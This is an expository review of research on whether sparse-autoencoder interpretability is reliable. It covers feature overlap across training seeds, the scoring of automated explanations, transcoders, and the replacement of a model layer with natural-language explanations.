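# What Gonçalo Paulo's results imply about the reliability of interpretability based on sparse autoencoders

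## Sparse autoencoders and the claims made for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. From 2023 on they became one of the field's main tools, and researchers scaled them up to models as large as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Part of their appeal was safety, since a readable inventory of a model's inner parts might let people look for dangerous behaviour before it occurred. Since 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, an interpretability researcher at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, has published experiments that bear on how reliable such an inventory is.

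### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer contains a feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units are the model's neurons.

The simplest way to interpret a model would be to look at each neuron and note what makes it fire. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for a left-facing curve, and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks do behave like this, but the team found them to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In a well-known example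 from an image model, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Using the extra directions causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Interference is low if features are sparse, because features that are seldom active are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in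 a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when features were often active, but stored more, with some interference, when they were rare. Each neuron in such a network is one axis of the space, and many feature directions have a component along it, so the neuron responds to many features.

This account is the reason SAEs exist, and in late 2026 it is in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes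 them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, side with Cammarata but grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. When Paulo began this work, though, most of the field assumed that the neuron was the wrong unit of analysis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

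An SAE takes an activation vector and rewrites it as the sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. If the superposition account is right, the learned vectors should line up with the directions of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, write the whole network in one line:

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d

The computation runs as follows.

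1. The input x is the vector of activations that the language model produces for one token at one place, for instance the output of the feedforward network in its sixth layer.
2. The encoder turns x into a list of scores, one for each hidden unit, or latent. E is a matrix with one row per latent, and the product Ex measures how strongly x points along each row. The encoder bias e holds one number per latent and shifts each score up or down.
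3. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The scores that survive are the activations of the latents.
4. The decoder builds a vector out of the survivors. D is a matrix with one column per latent. The decoder multiplies each column by the activation of its latent, sums the results and adds the decoder bias d, which is the same vector for every input. The outcome, x̂, is the reconstruction.

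Suppose an SAE has four latents and k is 2. If the scores are 0.1, 3.0, −0.4 and 1.2, TopK leaves 0, 3.0, 0 and 1.2, and the reconstruction is 3.0 times the second column of D, plus 1.2 times the fourth, plus d. Real SAEs have far more latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with fewer than 60 latents active at a time, and one of them had about 131,000 latents in total.

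Training adjusts E, e, D and d over billions of tokens of text to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between x and x̂. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights, so two runs with different seeds start with different weights even if they see the same text in the same order.

TopK was used on images before it was used on language models. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the k highest activities in the hidden layer of an autoencoder for images, and found that this led to better classification than several more elaborate methods. Many of the first SAEs for language models were instead trained with an L1 penalty added to the reconstruction error. This penalty is proportional to the total activation of the latents and pushes most of them to zero. Researchers have to tune its strength, whereas with TopK they choose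 the number of active latents directly.

Training an SAE minimises an error that does not measure whether the latents are meaningful. It produces a set of unlabelled latents, each with an encoder vector (its row of E) and a decoder vector (its column of D). Researchers then have to find out whether a given latent stands for a concept and, if so, which one. Paulo and Belrose therefore reserve the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may stand for.

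### How language models explain and test latents

A large SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI showed that this kind of work could be automated by having GPT-4 write and test explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline that does the same for SAE latents in three steps.

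The pipeline first runs a large body of text (10 million tokens in the original set-up) through the model and the SAE and records where each latent is active. It then shows a language model, the explainer, 40 excerpts in which a given latent is active. Each excerpt is 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed below. The explainer writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common. Finally, a language model acting as scorer receives that description and other excerpts, and predicts, using only the description, how the latent behaves on them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations for a million latents at $200.

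Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, illustrate the procedure with a latent that is active in phrases such as "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat". The explanation is "Units of measurement". There are three common ways to score it:

- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole excerpts and decides for each whether the latent is active anywhere in it. It should accept "10 tons of wheat" and reject "the dog was walking". The detection score is the share of correct answers. With equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, guessing yields 50%.
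- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads excerpts in which some tokens carry a mark, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. A mark on "kg" would be right and a mark on "steel" wrong. The fuzzing score is again the share of correct answers.
- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active on every token, perhaps a high number for "kg" and zero for "of" and "steel". The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

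Simulation is the oldest of the three and takes the most compute, since it requires a prediction at each token. Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing as substitutes that take less. They also justified the change by arguing that, because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, a good explanation should above all separate the texts that activate it from those that do not. The two scores also reveal different faults. For example, an explanation that names the right tokens but misses the contexts in which they matter can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

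### The hope of a complete list of features

The motivation for this work came largely from safety. Elhage and colleagues were interested in superposition because it was an obstacle to an ambitious plan to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by one of the same Anthropic researchers, explains why such a list would be valuable. People concerned with safety want to make claims like "a model will never lie", which cover every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Results in machine learning are ordinarily averages over a known distribution, and testing cannot cover all possible inputs. But if everything the model does passes through a fixed set of features, someone with the complete set can check the features instead. This search might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test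 for.

Olah called this "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working. It was a long-term aim that depended on solving superposition first, and SAEs looked like the solution. In 2023 two groups reported that SAE latents were easier to interpret than neurons, and a year later SAEs had been scaled to commercial models.

Smith (2024) questioned the plan in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, before Paulo and Belrose tested it. The plan was to list all features and check whether each is safe, and Smith traced it to the two Anthropic texts. Smith argued that the strong form of the assumption behind it was probably untrue, but added that it was unclear whether any individual researcher firmly held that form. Paulo and Belrose stated the assumption in a way that an experiment could address. They wrote that hopes of a complete list seem to presuppose that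 there is "a unique, objective decomposition of a neural network ..." and that SAEs can find it.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

An auditor might train an SAE on a model, read all the explanations, find none about deceiving the user, and conclude that the model does not deceive. Even if the auditor reads carefully, this conclusion could be wrong for three unrelated reasons.

The training run may have missed the feature. Another run on the same model and text, with a different seed, might have produced a latent for deception. An SAE is reliable in the sense of *repeatability* if repeating the training produces the same features. If each of two runs contains meaningful latents that the other lacks, neither can be the complete list. Agreement between runs is less informative, because two runs of one method can share a bias, so it would not prove that the features are the model's own.

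The latent may also exist but have a misleading description. The explainer received 40 excerpts, and if all of them were dialogue, it may have written "dialogue in fiction" for a latent that is also active when the model misleads someone. This is a problem with the *accuracy of the explanations*, meaning whether the text attached to a latent correctly describes when it is active and when it is not. Detection, fuzzing and simulation are attempts to measure this accuracy.

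The last possibility is that the deception depends on something the SAE doesn't capture. The reconstruction x̂ is never exactly equal to x, and the model may use the difference. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the parts, taken together, reproduce what the model computes. The usual test is to replace x with x̂ as the model runs and measure how much worse it then predicts text, which is called the loss increase.

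An SAE can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. It might learn the same latents in every training run but miss much of what the model uses, or reconstruct activations closely with latents that nobody can describe.

### Paulo's five papers

Nora Belrose, also at EleutherAI, co-authored all five relevant papers. The paper on seeds concerns repeatability. The paper on the explanation pipeline and the later one on evaluation both concern the accuracy of explanations. In the evaluation paper, Paulo and Belrose tried to measure a latent's interpretability without having a model write an explanation.

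The remaining two papers mainly concern faithfulness. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs with transcoders, sparse networks that predict the output of a model component from its input. Belrose suggested that transcoders might be the better design, and Paulo trained most of the networks and ran the experiments. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses explanations for a harder task than scoring. Paulo and Belrose had a second language model predict the activations of latents from the explanations and the surrounding text, fed those predictions back into the original model, and measured how well it still worked. A grant from Open Philanthropy supported both projects.

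The pipeline paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and two of the others appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

| Paper | First posted | Venue | Paulo's co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation pipeline (Paulo and colleagues) | October 2024 | ICML 2025 | Alex Mallen, Caden Juang, Nora Belrose |
| Seed dependence (Paulo and Belrose) | January 2025 | ICLR 2026 | Nora Belrose |
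| Transcoders (Paulo and colleagues) | January 2025 | Preprint | Stepan Shabalin, Nora Belrose |
| Rewriting a transformer (Paulo and Belrose) | January 2025 | Preprint | Nora Belrose |
| Evaluation without explanations (Paulo and Belrose) | July 2025 | ICLR 2026 | Nora Belrose |

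## Whether two training runs find the same features

Paulo and Belrose tested repeatability by training SAEs on the same model and the same text, in the same order, changing only the random seed. Their main experiment used Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and learned to reconstruct the output of the model's sixth feedforward network over 8 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose then counted the features that two of these SAEs shared.

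### Matching the latents

Shared features can't be counted by comparing latents with the same index, because latents have no fixed order. If you shuffle an SAE's latents, moving each encoder row together with its decoder column, the reconstructions stay the same. The same feature may therefore be latent 12 in one SAE and latent 9,000 in another.

Paulo and Belrose paired every latent in the first SAE with exactly one latent in the second. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose that SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities between their decoder vectors:

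| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. Its similarities are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.65, which add up to 2.20. Pairing the latents in numerical order gives a total of 1.80, and the other four pairings give 1.00 or less.

The algorithm gives every latent a partner, however poor the match, so Paulo and Belrose required a similarity of at least 0.7, which only A1 and B1 reach in the example. They also ran the algorithm on the encoder vectors, because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out identical but can diverge during training. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents with a similarity of at least 0.7. So at most one of the three features in the example is shared, and none is if A1 and B1 fail the encoder test.

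In the real SAEs, the similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low, so the exact threshold matters less. The share of common features also hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose switched algorithms and simply took each latent's nearest neighbour in the other SAE.

### How much the runs had in common

By this measure, the two Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, shared 30%.

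Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they compared more runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unique to one run even after many more, although that is an extrapolation from nine runs.

In an earlier blog post about the same experiment, EleutherAI reported that 53% of latents were shared, compared with 42% in the conference paper. Both used the same model, dictionary size, amount of text and 0.7 threshold. The post's definition did not explicitly require the encoder and decoder matchings to choose the same partner, but this can't explain the gap, because the threshold already excluded over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagreed. The post also reported that the share of latents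 unique to one SAE fell to 35% after three runs, whereas in the paper this took nine. Paulo and Belrose did not explain the revision. The conference paper's figure is the one to use.

The overlap also depended on how they trained the SAEs. It fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs at the same level of sparsity. These differences help explain why earlier researchers found over 90% of latents shared between GPT-2 runs. They had used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which apply an L1 penalty and keep every positive score.

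SAEs that share starting weights can also look more alike than they otherwise would. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. Other researchers had matched latents across layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspected that the matching had worked because of the shared seed.

### Unpaired latents that make sense

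In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose called the unpaired latents "orphans" and noted that many were quite interpretable, so an auditor can't dismiss them all as noise. For example, one latent in the first Pythia SAE had the explanation "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. The partner's explanation, about characters embedded within longer words, scored 0.56, barely better than guessing.

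Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, and most unpaired latents had low or middling scores. A high detection score is also weaker evidence of a real feature than it appears. Still, someone who had trained only the second SAE would have had no single latent pointing in that direction.

### What the disagreement implies

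Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features from an SAE are "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than an exhaustive and universal list. The evidence against an exhaustive list is good, since a single run misses interpretable latents that another run finds. They did not test whether the decomposition is useful, which depends on how SAEs perform in practical tasks.

Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Leask first moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller SAE by adding information it had lacked, so its dictionary was incomplete. Leask also trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder vectors of another SAE. Latents often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, so they were not the smallest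 units, and a larger dictionary does not simply add missing latents to a smaller one.

Paulo and Belrose attributed the disagreement between seeds to the nonconvex training objective. Such an objective can have many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves, and the random starting weights influence which one a run reaches. TopK may make this worse, because a tiny change in a score can switch a latent on or off.

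SAE training is nonconvex, so runs can end at different solutions, but this does not imply that the solutions are equally good or that they contain different features. Shuffling the latents of one SAE, for example, yields a vast number of equally good solutions with the same features. Paulo and Belrose remarked that one might have expected more overlap between local optima.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) rejected the pessimistic reading in *Position*, arguing that high consistency between runs is achievable and that researchers should report it as a standard measure. Their theoretical argument adapts a theorem about sparse data. Suppose that every activation is an exact combination of at most k dictionary vectors, that no two such combinations give the same activation, and that the data cover enough combinations. Two SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly must have the same dictionary,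 apart from the order and scale of its vectors. Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem shows only that a unique dictionary is possible in principle.

Song and colleagues obtained a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This score is the average similarity of matched decoder vectors, so it isn't comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of features found in both runs. The three-latent example above has an average of 0.73, although at most one of its three features is shared.

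Their experiments on artificial data give a stronger reason not to treat disagreement between runs as failure. They generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs over all 160 latents was only 0.77. The runs had found nearly the same true features and differed mainly in their spare latents.

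### Unstable latents in recurring subspaces

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues published the most substantial correction to Paulo and Belrose, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a similar decoder vector, again with a threshold of 0.7. This share averaged about 0.75. About half of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

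Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable latents mattered. They switched off a number of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents did far more harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's ability to predict the next token. Explanations for unstable latents also used the word "substring" more often, in 39% of cases compared with 11% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to "Tro" at the start of a word, whereas stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

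The decoder vectors of the unstable latents lay mostly in a subspace, a limited set of the possible directions, and the subspace from one run also fitted the unstable latents of other runs. Different runs may therefore cover the same subspace with different individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features could point in any direction and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time.

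On this account, a second run that lacks a latent may still contain the same information, because it may have represented the same region of activation space with different vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues noted that they had not shown this for every unstable latent. The subspace of unstable latents in GPT-2 is also much less restricted than a plane. By their measure, it has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents.

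The small effect on prediction is only partly reassuring about safety, because it is an average over ordinary text. A latent that matters only in rare situations adds almost nothing to that average, but it may be the kind an auditor is looking for when checking a model for deception.

Another control supports using stability as a test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still received high detection scores.

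### Why the two rates differ

The reappearance rate of 0.75 and the overlap of 42% measure different things. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a dictionary half the size. Their SAEs read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, whereas Paulo and Belrose's read the output of one feedforward network. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder vectors and let several latents match the same partner.

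Some of these differences probably matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their matching with the Hungarian algorithm and got almost the same result. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a close variant of Pythia 160M, and at the seventh layer 57% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs. That figure is above 42% even though the requirement is stricter than appearing in one other run, so the model and the dictionary size cannot explain the whole gap. Other possible causes are the encoder requirement, the place in the model and the training text, but neither team varied these one at a time.

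The same measurements only partly support Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that SAEs diverge as they grow. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at the fourth layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at the seventh layer of Pythia.

### The same test on transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed transcoders as a replacement for SAEs, but transcoders also depend on the seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied Paulo and Belrose's analysis to one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Two transcoders with about 32,000 latents each shared 9,800 of them, or 30%. Two with about a million latents each shared 22,000, or roughly 2%, so making the dictionary 32 times larger little more than doubled the number of repeatable latents.

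Many of those latents closely matched a single neuron already in the model, in both their encoder and decoder vectors. This was true of 7,600 of the 9,800 in the smaller transcoders and just under half in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the encoder vectors of TopK latents without a matching neuron often stayed close to their random starting positions, with a median similarity of 0.48. Much of the difference between seeds may therefore have been left over from the starting weights. However, transcoders with another activation rule, JumpReLU, had a substantial number of repeatable latents that matched no neuron.

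Shabalin and Piotrowski concluded that neurons are a stronger basis for interpretability than researchers usually assume. Their results also weaken the case for learning a dictionary, at least where its most repeatable entries could be read directly from the model.

### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

The simplest remedy would be to stop using TopK. At about 60 active latents per token, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, against 52% with TopK. However, the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found TopK more consistent than ReLU. They averaged their score over all latents, and the many rarely active latents in their ReLU SAEs lowered the average. This may partly explain why the results conflict, but it is still unclear which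 method is more consistent.

Another approach is to penalise large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, and the portion of surviving latents shared between runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But around 90% of the latents collapsed. In one configuration only about 1,700 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspected much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but did not compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

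*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder, which normally estimates the activations of all latents in one step. Choi and colleagues suspected that errors in these estimates push the dictionary in different directions in different runs. Their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning, instead searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary vectors for each input, and only then updates the dictionary. The average similarity between matched decoder vectors was 0.84, which was 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. The search adds computation to training, and Choi and colleagues tried the method only on small models.

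Researchers can also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. The method requires training several SAEs first, and because it favours latents that most runs find, it can discard a rare but meaningful one.

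None of these teams could have judged repeatability from the usual quality measures, because two SAEs can score nearly the same on them while sharing few latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It varied the amount of data, not the seed, but used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were enough to bring reconstruction close to the reference, yet only 2% of the latents matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

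## What automated explanations and their scores measure

Many latents that appeared in only one training run still seemed meaningful, mainly because a language model could describe them and the descriptions scored well. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the scores are. To check the scores, Paulo and colleagues had people read texts alongside an explanation and rate, from 1 to 4, how well the explanation described the latent's activity. The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 texts.

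Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the explanations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Surprisal scoring, which measures whether an explanation helps a language model predict the words of the texts that activate the latent, reached only 0.34. Embedding scoring, which uses a small model to turn the explanation and the texts into vectors and then compares them, reached only 0.32.

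The scores can also differ sharply for a single latent. One latent in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. According to its explanation, it responded to verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone, but it was actually active on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". The fuzzing test marked "is", and the scorer correctly accepted it. The detection test marked nothing, and since most English texts contain a linking verb, the scorer had to rely on the vague part of the explanation about tone. It rejected texts that activated the latent and accepted others that did not.

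### Explanations based on the strongest examples

The scores also depend on which texts researchers choose. Researchers often show the explainer only the texts on which a latent is most active, then test the explanation on similar texts. Paulo and colleagues found that such explanations had higher specificity but lower sensitivity, because they missed many texts on which the latent was weakly active.

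For example, one latent was most active on the word "buffer". An explanation based on its strongest examples described only buffers and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. An explanation based on the full range of activity also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy and scored 0.95 and 0.93. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown this difference.

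A wider sample can also make an explanation worse. Another latent responded to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the explainer identified this from the strongest examples. When given the full range, it wrote a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54. Across more than 500 latents, however, the wider sample was slightly better on average, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 compared with 0.73.

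### Latents that are easier to describe by their effects

A latent can be meaningful even if its explanation scores low. Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether an explanation fits the texts that activate a latent, but some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one, with a detection score of 0.6, that led Gemma 2 9B to produce words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple property in common.

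Paulo and his colleagues proposed intervention scoring for such cases. They strengthen a latent while the model generates text, and an explainer describes the effect. A scorer model is then given text generated with and without the change. The score is the average increase in the log-probability the scorer assigns to the description when given the changed text instead of the unchanged text. In the 32nd layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The correlation was weak in early layers, where strengthening a latent seldom had an effect that the explainer could describe.

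Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split with different measures. Their input score is high if a latent responds to the same words that its decoder vector promotes, and their output score is high if strengthening the latent makes the model more likely to produce those words. In two Gemma 2 models, few latents scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. Steering worked two to three times better when Arad and colleagues excluded latents with low output scores. An auditor who keeps only the latents with good detection or fuzzing scores may therefore discard some that most clearly influence what the model writes.

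### Replacing part of a model with explanations

Paulo and Belrose put the explanations to a much harder test by using them to predict the latents' activations and feeding those predictions back into the original model. If the explanations fully described when the latents are active, the model should have kept working almost normally.

They tried this on the feedforward network in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They first replaced the network with a skip transcoder, a transcoder with an added linear path from input to output. It had 32,768 latents, 32 of them active for each token. Llama 3 8B then read each latent's explanation and a passage of text, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token fitted the explanation. With 10,000 passages, this required about 330 million predictions.

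Llama's raw predictions were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose corrected them with quantile normalisation. For each latent, this method replaces every prediction with the true activation of the same rank. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, only the highest thousandth of the predictions for it stay above zero. Paulo and Belrose then passed the corrected predictions through TopK and the decoder to produce an output for the layer, and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token.

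The rewritten model did about as well as a version of Pythia that had seen only 10 to 15% of its training data. The transcoder itself caused some of this damage, since even with its true activations the model did only about as well as a version 25% of the way through training. Setting the output to zero raised the loss by about as much as using the explanations did, so the explanations added almost nothing. The result was even worse without quantile normalisation. Paulo and Belrose repeated the test with an SAE on the residual stream and got similar results.

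The comparison with zero is less certain than it appears. A typical latent in this transcoder is active on about one token in a thousand, so 10,000 passages contain only about ten active cases for calibrating predictions of its activation. When Paulo and Belrose calibrated with the true activations from the test passages, the rewritten model did better than the model with the output set to zero. They expected a larger sample to have a similar effect, but testing one would have cost too much.

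### Why a good score allows so many false positives

Paulo and Belrose attributed the failure mainly to low specificity. For any token, 32 of the transcoder's latents should be active and the other 32,736 should not. At 99% specificity, the predictor would wrongly mark 1% of the inactive latents as active, or about 330 false activations per token. The measured specificity was about 80%, which implies roughly 6,500 false activations. Quantile normalisation removes most of these errors by setting low predictions to zero, but it also removes many correct predictions.

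Detection and fuzzing scores do not reveal the problem because the tests usually contain equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Suppose that an explanation has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. On 100 active and 100 inactive examples, the scorer gets 80 of each right, for a respectable score of 0.80. Now suppose that the latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, and apply the same explanation to a million tokens of ordinary text:

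- Of the 1,000 tokens on which the latent is active, the scorer identifies 800.
- Of the 999,000 on which it is inactive, the scorer wrongly calls 199,800 active.
- Only 800 of the 200,600 tokens called active are correct, a precision of about 0.4%.

The calculation matters even though an auditor can read a latent's true activations instead of predicting them. It implies that the latent would be inactive on more than 99% of the tokens that seem to fit its explanation. A text could therefore contain deception even when a latent labelled "deception" is inactive.

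The inactive examples are also too easy to tell apart from the active ones. Paulo and colleagues chose the inactive ones at random, and since most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data, a random text seldom resembles the texts that activate a given latent. They noted that such examples cannot show whether a latent responds to a word in general or only in a particular context.

Poor prediction by Llama could also explain some of the errors. In an earlier experiment on Gemma 2 9B, EleutherAI found a sensitivity of about 40% and a specificity of about 90%. A larger predictor, Llama 3.1 70B, raised the average sensitivity only from 0.42 to 0.44, while giving the smaller model each explanation's fuzzing score raised it to 0.58. The scores therefore help identify which explanations to trust, although an explanation with a high score can still be imprecise. How strongly a latent was active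 was harder to predict than whether it was active, with correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 between predicted and true values.

### Judging latents without explanations

A low score can mean that a latent has no clear meaning, or that the explainer failed to describe its meaning. Paulo and Belrose tried to distinguish these cases with intruder detection, a test that uses no explanation. The judge is given five short texts and has to pick out the intruder, the only one that does not activate the latent. The other four all come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activity. Every text has some tokens marked, at random in the intruder, so the judge cannot identify the intruder just by looking for marks.

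Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and 78% of the time when the active texts came from the top of the activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. A person could therefore recognise a pattern in most of these latents without a written description.

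A language model could stand in for the human judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Claude had an advantage because only it did the same task as the judges. The sample was also only 56 latents, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.52 to 0.81 for fuzzing and from about 0.74 to 0.90 for Claude. The judges had designed the test, and the check of whether two people agreed used only 40 latents with three to five questions each.

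Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method, example embedding scoring. A small model turns texts into vectors, and the score measures whether texts that activate a latent are closer to one another than to texts that don't. The score's correlation with the human judges was only 0.48, possibly because the small model gave little weight to the marked tokens.

A variant of the intruder test helps explain why the strongest examples can mislead. All five texts activated the same latent, but the intruder did so at a different strength. When four texts came from the top tenth of the activation range and the intruder from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. If the latent had meant the same thing at every strength, the result should have been close to chance, which is 20%.

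### How stable the scores are

If a score describes a latent, it should not change much when researchers repeat the test with new examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. On its scale, 1 means all of the variation, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When the researchers drew new example texts at random, detection reached only 0.18 on Pythia 160M and 0.07 on Apertus 8B, both open models, while fuzzing reached 0.35 and 0.16. When they only reworded the explanations, detection was stable, at 0.82 and 0.93, but fuzzing stayed below 0.3.

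Average scores changed little between draws of examples, but the ten latents with the highest detection scores in one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be in the top ten of another. A single latent's score, such as the 0.865 for the one about Supreme Court citations, is therefore weaker evidence than an average over many latents. The instability may be smaller in Paulo's pipeline, which draws its examples from 10 million tokens. Van der Ben and colleagues used only 320,000 tokens per collection of text, and rare latents have few active examples in so small a sample.

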